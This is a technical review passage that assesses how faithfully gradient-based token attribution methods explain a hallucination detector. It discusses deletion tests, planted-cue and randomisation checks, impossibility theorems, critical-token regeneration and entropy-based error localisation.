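An attribution method is faithful if its scores match each token's real effect on the model's output, regardless of which word is false. Whether an answer is faithful to its source text is a separate question. If a proxy classifier relies mostly on "largest", a faithful method gives "largest" the highest score, even though "Sydney" is the error. Wang and colleagues compare token selectors by the AUROC of the finished detector, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. Other researchers test faithfulness directly by changing the input, planting a cue they know the model uses, or scrambling the model's weights.

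### Removing or keeping the highest-scored tokens

The most common test removes the tokens with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. A companion test keeps only those tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the two measures as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

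where $f(x)$ is the output for the full text and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored tokens. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on the tokens that it ranks first. Its sufficiency should be low, because those tokens alone nearly reproduce the output.

Suppose a detector gives the Sydney answer a 0.70 probability of being a hallucination, and that removing "largest" lowers this to 0.35 while removing "Sydney" lowers it to 0.55. At $k = 1$, a method that ranks "largest" first then has a comprehensiveness of 0.35, and one that ranks "Sydney" first has 0.15.

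Deletion curves extend the test by removing more and more tokens, and insertion curves start from an empty text and add tokens back, beginning with the highest score. Besides the deletion test described earlier, Huang and Chan ran an insertion test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in steps of 5% of the tokens, and included random scores in both. Since the tests measure how readily the classification flips, higher is better for deletion and lower for insertion:

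| Scores | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |

All three attribution methods beat random scores on average, clearly for insertion and narrowly for deletion. On film reviews, the longer of the two types of sentiment text tested, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random scores at deletion with both models.

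The main weakness of these tests is that deleting tokens leaves text unlike any the model was trained on. Without "Sydney", the answer reads "The capital of Australia is, the country's largest city." A classifier that learned from whole sentences might change its estimate because the grammar is broken, and the change would then be weak evidence of how it used "Sydney" in the intact sentence. Keeping only the top tokens damages the text even more, leaving just "Sydney largest". Comparing a method with random deletion controls for some of this damage, but a method still scores better if it happens to remove words that the sentence's grammar depends on.

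### A bias towards methods that keep more words

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer version of the test in 2024, which treats each token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, it keeps the token with probability $1 - s_i$. The test then compares next-token distributions by their Hellinger distance $H$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

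$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H(P_X, P_0) - H(P_X, P_{\text{kept}})\big)}{H(P_X, P_0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P_X, P_{\text{removed}})}{H(P_X, P_0)}$$

Here $P_X$ is the distribution for the original text and $P_0$ is the one for a text of zeros. $P_{\text{kept}}$ and $P_{\text{removed}}$ are the distributions after the test has mostly kept or mostly removed the high-scored tokens. Higher is better for both measures. The measures are meant to avoid unnatural inputs, but as Huang and Chan define the masking, every sampled text still has whole tokens blanked out, so the inputs are still unnatural.

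Huang and Chan found another fault. A method whose scores are higher on average keeps more words, and a text with more words left gives a prediction closer to the original. On film reviews with Llama, they obtained these results for sufficiency:

| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input × Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
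| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores contain no information about the model, but they did much better than all three methods because they left four times as much of the review in place.

The correction is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.28. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.47. The ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

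### The corrected results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan give two sets of corrected results, and the two do not fully agree. The first, which appears to be the earlier one, uses three random maskings per text. It covers two sets of film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about short stories, and biographies. The averages over the five datasets are:

| Measure and model | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | Random |
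|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.339 | 0.331 | 0.329 | 0.379 |
| Sufficiency, Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.906 | 0.872 | 0.974 | 1.078 |
| Comprehensiveness, Mistral-7B | 0.399 | 0.373 | 0.401 | 0.548 |

Random scores beat all three methods in three of the four rows and nearly tie with two of them in the fourth. Taken at face value, this would mean that the attribution scores contain almost no usable information about these models.

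The comprehensiveness averages for Llama are unreliable, however, because one dataset, BoolQ, dominates them. Random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 2.38 on BoolQ. A value above 1 means that blanking out some of the tokens moved the prediction further than blanking out all of them. Since the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, a ratio of 2.38 means that blanking out all the tokens moved the prediction by 0.42 or less, and dividing by such small numbers inflates the result. Without BoolQ, Input × Gradient would average 0.78 and random scores 0.75.

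For Mistral, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness on all five datasets. Huang and Chan suggest that the model relies on broad context more than on a few key tokens. They attribute this partly to grouped-query attention, but Llama-3.1 uses it too. A simpler explanation may be that random deletion spreads the damage over the whole text.

The other set of results uses 15 maskings per text and includes the larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also includes a fixed-attention variant of the test, in which the model reuses the attention weights it computed for the original text. Removing a token then changes the content that the model passes along but not the attention weights.

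| Measure and model | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Sufficiency, Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attention | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.482 |
| Sufficiency, Mistral-7B, fixed attention | 0.551 | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.476 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.377 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attention | 0.526 | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.466 |
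| Comprehensiveness, Mistral-7B, fixed attention | 0.609 | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.602 |

Here all three methods clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, but they clearly beat them on comprehensiveness only for the 8B Llama with fixed attention. The near-tie for Mistral comes from one dataset of film reviews, where random scores reached 1.03. On the other four datasets, DeepLIFT averages 0.58 and random scores average 0.49. For the 70B model, the tie doesn't come from any single dataset, and Input × Gradient does no better than chance at finding the tokens whose removal changes the prediction most.

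The results are probably better with fixed attention because a gradient describes the model's behaviour near the original text. When a token is removed and the model can shift its attention to other words, the gradient predicts the effect less accurately. The results also give little reason to prefer DeepLIFT to Input × Gradient, which takes less compute. The two differ by 0.01 or less in every row of both tables except one, where Input × Gradient is ahead.

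These experiments attribute the probability of the next token or of a label word, whereas LAFaCT attributes a proxy's verdict on a finished answer. The proxy is built on the same kind of transformer layers, so the same difficulties probably arise, but nobody has run the corrected test on it.

### Replacing tokens instead of deleting them

Shilpika and colleagues avoid leaving gaps in the text. Their attribution score compares the probability of a response $r$ given the real prompt $p$ with its average probability when other tokens $v$ take the place of token $i$:

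$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\, P(v \mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

The second factor in the sum is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the prompt, so implausible replacements add little to it. If a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.90 after the original question but only 0.03 on average when other words replace "Australia", the score of "Australia" is $\log 30 \approx 3.4$.

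A negative score means that the response would have been more likely with another token. In one prompt that began with the label "Passage", a small Llama model gave a negative score to the second half of that word and preferred an ending that occurs in "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model's rambling answer became more coherent. This check changed the actual input, but it is a single case.

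They also compared their score with Input × Gradient and four other methods in tests of deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A fourth test, infidelity, measures how well the scores predict the change in output after random changes to the input. Their score usually beat the others or came close. The experiment covered only seven prompts and six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the results appear only as plots, so it cannot establish a ranking. It did not include DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM.

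Shilpika and colleagues caution that the outcome of a deletion test depends on whether it masks tokens or replaces them. They chose replacement, which may favour a score that is an average over replacements. The score also takes a lot of compute, because it sums over the whole vocabulary for every token of the prompt.

### Hidden messages in long prompts

Another kind of test uses inputs whose important parts are known in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a short message in a long irrelevant passage. The message gave the password to an invented place, "Hagazin", as "Yin", and the prompt ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed the token "Yin" to the tokens of the prompt. Only three parts of the prompt should matter: the opening instructions, the message and the question. The hit ratio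 is their share of the total attribution:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the instructions, message and question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

The table compares Input × Gradient with equal scores for every token and with AT2, the strongest existing method in most of the tests, which uses a learned linear model. The hit ratios are in per cent:

| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Equal scores | Input × Gradient | AT2 |
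|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 7.50 | 12.20 | 21.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,000 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 6.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 7.20 | 13.58 | 20.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 5.59 |

With 1,000 tokens, Input × Gradient put almost 90% of its total score on text unrelated to the password. With 4,000 tokens on Llama-2-7B, it did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which optimises a small change to the attention given to each token, put 42% of its total on text related to the password with 1,000 tokens on Llama-2-7B, and 19% with 4,000.

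In a heat map of AT2's scores, much of the total fell on common function words, such as "the", "is" and "of", and on punctuation and sentence breaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to distinguish tokens that attract attention because of their frequency or position from tokens that determine the output. A hallucination detector with the same problem would select articles and commas for reasons unrelated to the claim.

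The hit ratio falls with prompt length partly because the same few relevant tokens make up a smaller part of a longer prompt. Comparing each method with giving every token an equal score allows for this. On Mistral, the hit ratio of Input × Gradient was 1.9 times that of equal scores at 1,000 tokens and 2.5 times at 10,000, while AT2's advantage grew from 2.8 to 7.8 times. On Llama-2-7B, Input × Gradient lost its advantage as prompts got longer.

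An attribution method with a low hit ratio can still rank tokens usefully. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and had models answer questions about what was left. With 90% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-8B answered 36% of the questions correctly with Input × Gradient scores, 46% with AT2 scores and 5% with equal scores. This result is somewhat encouraging for LAFaCT, which depends on the ranking as well as the size of the scores.

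The test assumes that text irrelevant to a human reader has no effect on the model. A full stop in the irrelevant passage could still influence the computation slightly, and a faithful method should then give it a nonzero score. Zhang and colleagues did not check this assumption separately.

Their experiments included Input × Gradient but not DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. The prompts were also far longer than the answers in LAFaCT's experiments, which were at most 256 tokens long. But even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total attribution went to irrelevant text.

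### Planted shortcuts, signs and baselines

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in the training data so that they knew which tokens a classifier had learned to use. They inserted invented tokens into copies of some film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the others, a token counted only if a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

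To confirm that the classifiers used the planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts where only those tokens predicted the label. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, and classifiers trained without it were right half the time. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of them that it puts at the top of the ranking. The averages over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, in per cent, are:

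| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 98 | 61 |
| Gradient, signed average | 42 | 35 |
| Input × Gradient, signed sum | 44 | 82 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 44 | 88 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 65 | 84 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 36 | 82 |

BERT is an early transformer, and an LSTM is a recurrent network. The Integrated Gradients results in the table are for the raw score before the sigmoid, with each token's signed contributions added together.

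The first two rows use the same gradients, but taking the L2 norm instead of a signed average raised precision on BERT from 42% to 98%. This supports LAFaCT's use of the norm if the aim is only to find the tokens a classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, and they combined the contributions from LAFaCT's other methods by signed sums, so the result does not directly apply to any of these methods.

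The choice of baseline also had a large, though smaller, effect. On BERT, replacing the mask token with padding reduced the precision of Integrated Gradients from 65% to 36%. With padding and the probability after the sigmoid as the target, precision fell to 27%, the lowest for Integrated Gradients on BERT. LAFaCT also uses padding and attributes a probability. Its method and language models are different, so it may not lose as much precision, but repeating the selector comparison with other baselines and with the raw score would take little work.

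Results on one architecture or kind of cue did not reliably predict results on others. The L2 norm of the gradient was the best of these methods on BERT but far from the best on the LSTM. Input × Gradient found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but only 35% of the planted tokens in long reviews where the cue required two tokens.

Planted shortcuts are an imperfect test because they are much simpler than the patterns a classifier learns from real data. A factuality classifier probably combines weak signs from many tokens, and a method that can find a single decisive planted token may misjudge how much each of many tokens contributes. Researchers could still test LAFaCT this way by adding a harmless marker word to false answers in the training set, retraining the proxy, and checking whether DeepLIFT ranks the marker first.

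### Randomising the model

If attribution scores describe what a model has learned, they should change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights, either layer by layer or all at once, and comparing the scores before and after. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient scores are $(w_1, w_2)$, so they change whenever the weights do.

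A second version of the test trains the same network on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the methods that produced much the same map whether the labels were real or shuffled, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, so its failure does not show that plain Grad-CAM fails.

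*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT's scores for images changed when the model's weights were randomised. The evidence for Input × Gradient is less favourable. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its map for a handwritten-digit classifier still showed the outline of a 3 after randomisation. The outline came from the input, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.

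The same could happen with text. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients multiply by the difference between a token's embedding $x_i$ and the baseline embedding $x_i'$. Suppose a scrambled model gives every number in the embedding an independent random multiplier with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected square of the token's L2 norm is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_i^2\big] = \sigma^2\, \lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert_2^2$$

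Tokens whose embeddings lie far from the padding token's embedding would tend to rank high even if the model had learned nothing. Running LAFaCT with a randomised proxy and language model would show how much of its ranking comes from the embeddings alone.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that produced pure noise would also give different scores for a randomised model.

### Disagreement between methods

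Attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, while Integrated Gradients accounts for the difference between the input and a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends that researchers report the baseline and other assumptions along with the scores. Agreement between methods does not prove that their scores are faithful, since the methods may share the same approximation, as DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient may do on Llama.

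### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what attribution scores can reveal. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. For these methods, no rule that uses only the scores to infer how the output would respond if an input changed can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have if its function stood alone.

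A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and two possible models:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad g(x) = \min(x,\; 3 - x)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both. But raising the input from 2 to 2.2 increases $f$ from 1 to 1.1 and reduces $g$ from 1 to 0.8. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a higher input would raise or lower the output. We could tell from the ordinary gradient, which is 0.5 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

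The theorems make two main assumptions. First, the input can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question. Second, the model could be any function in a rich class that includes enough piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the results for continuous inputs but expect them to hold for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

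The theorems are worst-case results. A rule has to work for every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce, so the theorems do not imply that attribution is wrong for any particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight tabular and image datasets, which suggests that the problem is not confined to contrived functions. Linear models are an exception, since most attribution methods describe them correctly. For infinitely small changes to the input, the ordinary gradient is reliable, but complete and linear methods are not, because their scores still depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far from the input.

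DeepLIFT is complete, so the single-input example applies to it. The general theorem may not, because DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network carries out its calculation and not just on the function it computes. Input × Gradient and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Taking the L2 norm of Integrated Gradients contributions cannot help, because no later calculation can restore information that the contributions lack.

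*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proposes a practical alternative, which is to state the question precisely and run the model many times. To learn whether the proxy's output depends on "Sydney", one could substitute "Canberra", "Melbourne" and other cities and record the factual probability each time. Testing ten replacements for each of the 13 tokens would take 130 runs through the lower half of the language model, compared with two forward passes and one backward pass for DeepLIFT. That is too slow for screening every answer, but fast enough to check DeepLIFT's rankings on a sample of them.

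## Whether the highlighted token is the source of the error

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can highlight a correct word, because it shows only which tokens the proxy classifier relied on. Wang and colleagues define the signals that LAFaCT traces as whatever features the proxy learns for separating factual answers from hallucinated ones. Those may be features that merely correlate with falsehood, such as hedging, topic or length.

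Length is an especially awkward correlate because it isn't a property of any single token. If wrong answers tended to be longer and the proxy used length as a signal, a complete method such as Integrated Gradients would still have to divide the effect of length among the tokens, so some tokens would get scores unrelated to their meaning.

### Comparing the scores with GPT-4's key tokens

To check whether high scores fall on important words, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark the "key tokens" in answers to TruthfulQA. They defined these as the shortest words or phrases that state the core factual claim or contain an incorrect element. In their box plot, key tokens have much higher Factual Criticality than the rest. They report no precision or recall, so we don't know how many of the highest-scoring tokens GPT-4 had marked, or how many of the marked tokens LAFaCT would select.

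GPT-4 marked true claims as well as false ones, so the result suggests only that attribution finds the words that state a claim, not that it finds the error. A rule that picked out nouns and numbers might do equally well, and Wang and colleagues do not compare the marks with such a rule, with log-probability or with entropy.

Differences in answer length could also account for part of the gap, because a token's Factual Criticality is its share of the answer's total. Suppose a 10-token answer and a 50-token answer each have six key tokens, and all tokens within an answer score equally. Each token then scores 10% in the short answer and 2% in the long one. Across both answers, key tokens average 6% and the others 2.7%, even though key tokens score no higher than the others within either answer. Comparing tokens only within the same answer would remove this effect, but Wang and colleagues do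 not say whether they did so.

### LAFaCT's examples and failures

Wang and colleagues also show three answers with the tokens coloured by score. One question was which Boston baseball team is known for raising awareness of the disease ALS. The model answered "Boston Red Sox" instead of "Boston College", and "Red Sox" got high scores. This is a fairly easy case, since almost every other word in the answer repeats the question or is filler.

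In a more informative example, the model was asked how much NASA spent on developing a pen that could write in space. It replied that NASA spent nothing because writing in space is impossible. Both halves of the answer make a claim, but the high scores were on the second, the only part that Wang and colleagues call incorrect.

The third answer is true. It describes a saying about insanity as "often misattributed to Einstein", and those words scored highly. They carry the claim, which could explain their scores. But TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so its true answers probably contain many words like "misattributed", and the proxy may have learned to associate such words with true answers. One could test this by giving the proxy false answers that use the same words, such as a claim that one of Einstein's real sayings is misattributed. A reader also can't tell from the colouring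 that "Red Sox" is an error and "misattributed" is not, because LAFaCT's scores have no sign.

Wang and colleagues also describe two failures. One is the sandwich problem described earlier, where the correct steps may have diluted the signal of the error. It is debatable which token in that answer is wrong. The model wrote that the sandwich cost "$6 x 3 = $18". The multiplication is correct, but the 6 is the price of two soups, and the problem calls for the price of one. The 18 and the total of 27 follow from that mistake. Highlighting "18" would show the reader a wrong price, but the calculation went wrong at the "6".

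In the other failure, the model wrongly answered that the Stegosaurus and the T-Rex lived closer together in time than the T-Rex and humans. LAFaCT gave high scores to the words about time but still accepted the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model firmly believed this misconception, so its hidden states lacked the usual signs of fabrication. If so, selecting better tokens would not have helped. They do not test this explanation, and it cannot apply to most common misconceptions, since LAFaCT reached an AUROC of 88% on TruthfulQA.

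### The first false word and its consequences

One false word can lead a model to write several more. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. To answer a question, the model first had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 30 or so tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. The model also placed her in a film she did not appear in.

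The finished text therefore contains a wrong name, a false claim about a film and a wrong final answer. A proxy trained on whole answers could detect the error from any of these. Attribution explains the proxy's estimate for this fixed text, but if the model had written "Robin" instead of "Mia", most of what followed would have been different. The claim about the film could get the highest score even though correcting it alone would leave the answer wrong.

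Uncertainty scores are more likely to point to the start of such a chain. The model's uncertainty was high before "Mia" and very low afterwards, much as it drops after the first token of a false name. Bigelow and colleagues note that the model's estimated confidence in its answer would be about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last.

### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to trace influence through the generated text. Their framework, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to divide each generated token's prediction among all the tokens before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If $T_{ij}$ is the original score of token $j$ for the later token $i$, the direct influence is

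$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},\, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},\, 0)}$$

The total influence also includes indirect routes:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ covers routes through two, and so on. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because each token can influence only later tokens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first "Mia" gets 0.8 of its influence from the birth date in the question and 0.2 from the rest of the question. The final answer gets 0.1 directly from the date, 0.1 directly from the rest of the question and 0.8 from the first "Mia". The total influence of the date on the final answer is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74$, and that of the rest of the question is 0.26. An attribution based only on direct influence would give the two equal weight.

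Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, using three datasets that require multi-step reasoning. To save computation, they traced influence between sentences instead of tokens. They report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40% over attributions that ignore influence between generated sentences.

CAGE is meant to explain an output in terms of the prompt, and Walker and Ewetz do not use it to find errors. Its graph could also rank generated tokens by their influence on the final answer, and the first "Mia" would then score 0.8. But "Robin" could score just as high in a correct answer, so a detector would still have to identify which influential tokens are false. Walker and Ewetz also describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. The graph covers only the text the model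 wrote, so it can't show what would have followed a different name.

### Replacing a token and regenerating the rest

A stronger test is to replace a token, have the model write the rest again, and measure how often the final answer changes. Orgad and colleagues also change a token in their test for exact answer tokens, but they disregard the text after it.

Bigelow and colleagues began with one answer from GPT-3.5. At each position, they considered up to ten tokens to which the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. For every candidate token $w$ at position $t$, this gave a list $o_{t,w}$ of the probabilities of the possible final answers. They measured the effect of replacing the original token $w^*$ by the distance between two such lists:

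$$d = \lVert o_{t,w} - o_{t,w^*} \rVert_2$$

Suppose that 95% of continuations after "Mia" end in Mia Sara and 5% in Robin Tunney, and that these figures are reversed after "Robin". The distance between the two distributions is then $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.27$. Replacing one article with another might leave the probabilities unchanged, giving a distance of 0.

They also looked for sudden changes in the likely final answer as the text progressed. They found at least one in 43% of answers on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects), 32% on HotpotQA (the source of the question about the actress) and 27% on GSM8K. These figures are rough because they tested only about 30 questions per dataset. Each answer required generating about a million tokens, which cost about $2.

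In one physics question, the decisive token was also the false one. The model set up a formula that gives the correct acceleration, 8.9 m/s², but wrote 9.8. It gave 54% probability to the digit 9 and 29% to the digit 8, so entropy would probably have flagged this position. In a GSM8K answer, by contrast, the likely result depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Neither token is false, so a token can determine whether an answer is right without being an error.

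Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, measured how often the decisive token and the error coincide. They took 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH, a set of harder problems, and generated 64 continuations after each token with Llama-3-8B. The critical token was the first one after which no continuation reached the right answer and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. They then compared it with the token that human annotators had marked as the error:

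| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| After the marked error | 32 | 31 |

When the critical token comes before the marked error, the model has already taken a wrong approach before making a visible mistake. In one example, no continuation after "owed" led to the right answer, while alternatives such as "paid" made success much more likely. When the critical token comes after the marked error, the model could still have reached the right answer after the mistake. A third of the critical tokens in GSM8K were function words or punctuation, which a selector limited to names and numbers would miss.

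The definition probably causes some of the mismatches. Suppose the marked error lowers the success rate from 60% to 3%. There is then an 86% chance that at least one of the 64 continuations succeeds, in which case the error does not count as critical. A later token that lowers the rate from 3% to zero would count instead, although it lowers the rate far less.

When Lin and colleagues prevented the model from writing the critical token, it solved about 30% of the problems in a single attempt and over 90% in at least one of 64 attempts. Some improvement was inevitable, because they had defined the critical token as one after which every attempt fails. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) includes a useful control, in which replacing its critical tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

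*Finding the Cracks* picks these tokens without regenerating text from every position. It rewords the question and checks whether the model would still choose the same tokens. The score of a token $a_i$ is the gap between the highest probability at that position and the probability of $a_i$:

$$\Delta(a_i) = \max_v P_i(v) - P_i(a_i)$$

If the model was sure of "Sydney" after the original question but gives "Canberra" 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.20 after the reworded one, "Sydney" scores 0.50. The score could therefore catch some errors where the model looks confident under a single wording.

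Lin and colleagues also propose training one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then looking for tokens that are unlikely under the first and likely under the second. For GSM8K, this takes as little as 0.002% of the computation needed to generate all the continuations. Like log-probability, the method relies on next-token probabilities, but it also learns from labelled answers. It could therefore fill a gap in the LAFaCT comparison, which has no method besides attribution that learns from labels.

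Regeneration can also find tokens in correct answers that are fact-critical but not false. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts a token as critical if every reasonable alternative, followed by greedy decoding, leads to a wrong final answer.

### Where entropy finds decision points

In long mathematical reasoning, high-entropy tokens often occur where a solution could go in different directions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve competition problems and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, while the top fifth had more than 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. The tokens with the lowest entropy were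 usually word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

They then changed the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it only for the top fifth of tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only for the rest. They also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. For an 8B model, training on only the top fifth worked about as well as training on all tokens. For a 32B model it worked better, by 7.7 and 11.0 percentage points on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. Training on only the other four fifths worked much worse.

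These results concern whole groups of tokens, so they don't show that any particular high-entropy token is false or changes the answer. "However" may introduce either a correction or a mistake, and the wrong number may come later, inside an expression where entropy is usually low. If the model was confident when it wrote the 6 in the sandwich problem, that token would have low entropy and wouldn't be highlighted.

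*Cliff Tokens* (2026) provides more direct evidence about failures by studying the tokens that trigger them in mathematical reasoning. It finds that between 38% and 82% of these tokens were the model's most probable choice, so unlucky sampling can't explain all the failures. The tokens generally had higher entropy than ordinary ones, but some occurred where the model was almost certain. The threshold for calling a position uncertain was only 0.0561, which is the entropy when one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has the rest. A position where the model is 95% sure would therefore still count as uncertain.

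A method can combine the two approaches by using entropy to choose candidate tokens and regeneration to test them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) removes tokens with extremely low entropy, then replaces each remaining candidate and regenerates the rest of its sentence. Regeneration is necessary because some uncertain tokens, such as connecting words, have little effect on the reasoning.

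Filtering by uncertainty saves computation but excludes confident errors before the test begins. Bigelow and colleagues' 5% threshold has the same effect. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.02, their method never tests "Canberra". Preventing the model from writing "Sydney", as Lin and colleagues do with critical tokens, would avoid this problem.

### Detectors trained on token labels

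If labels for individual tokens are available, a detector can learn to find errors without attribution. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes such detectors, called TokenHD, trained on mathematical solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. The training labels combined four other language models' marks of false passages, with more weight for the more reliable models. The reference labels for the test data came from GPT-5 and o3.

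The table gives token-level F1 scores, in per cent, on answers that contain errors:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 9.9 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.5 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 50.6 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
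| o4-mini | 71.4 | 67.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 |

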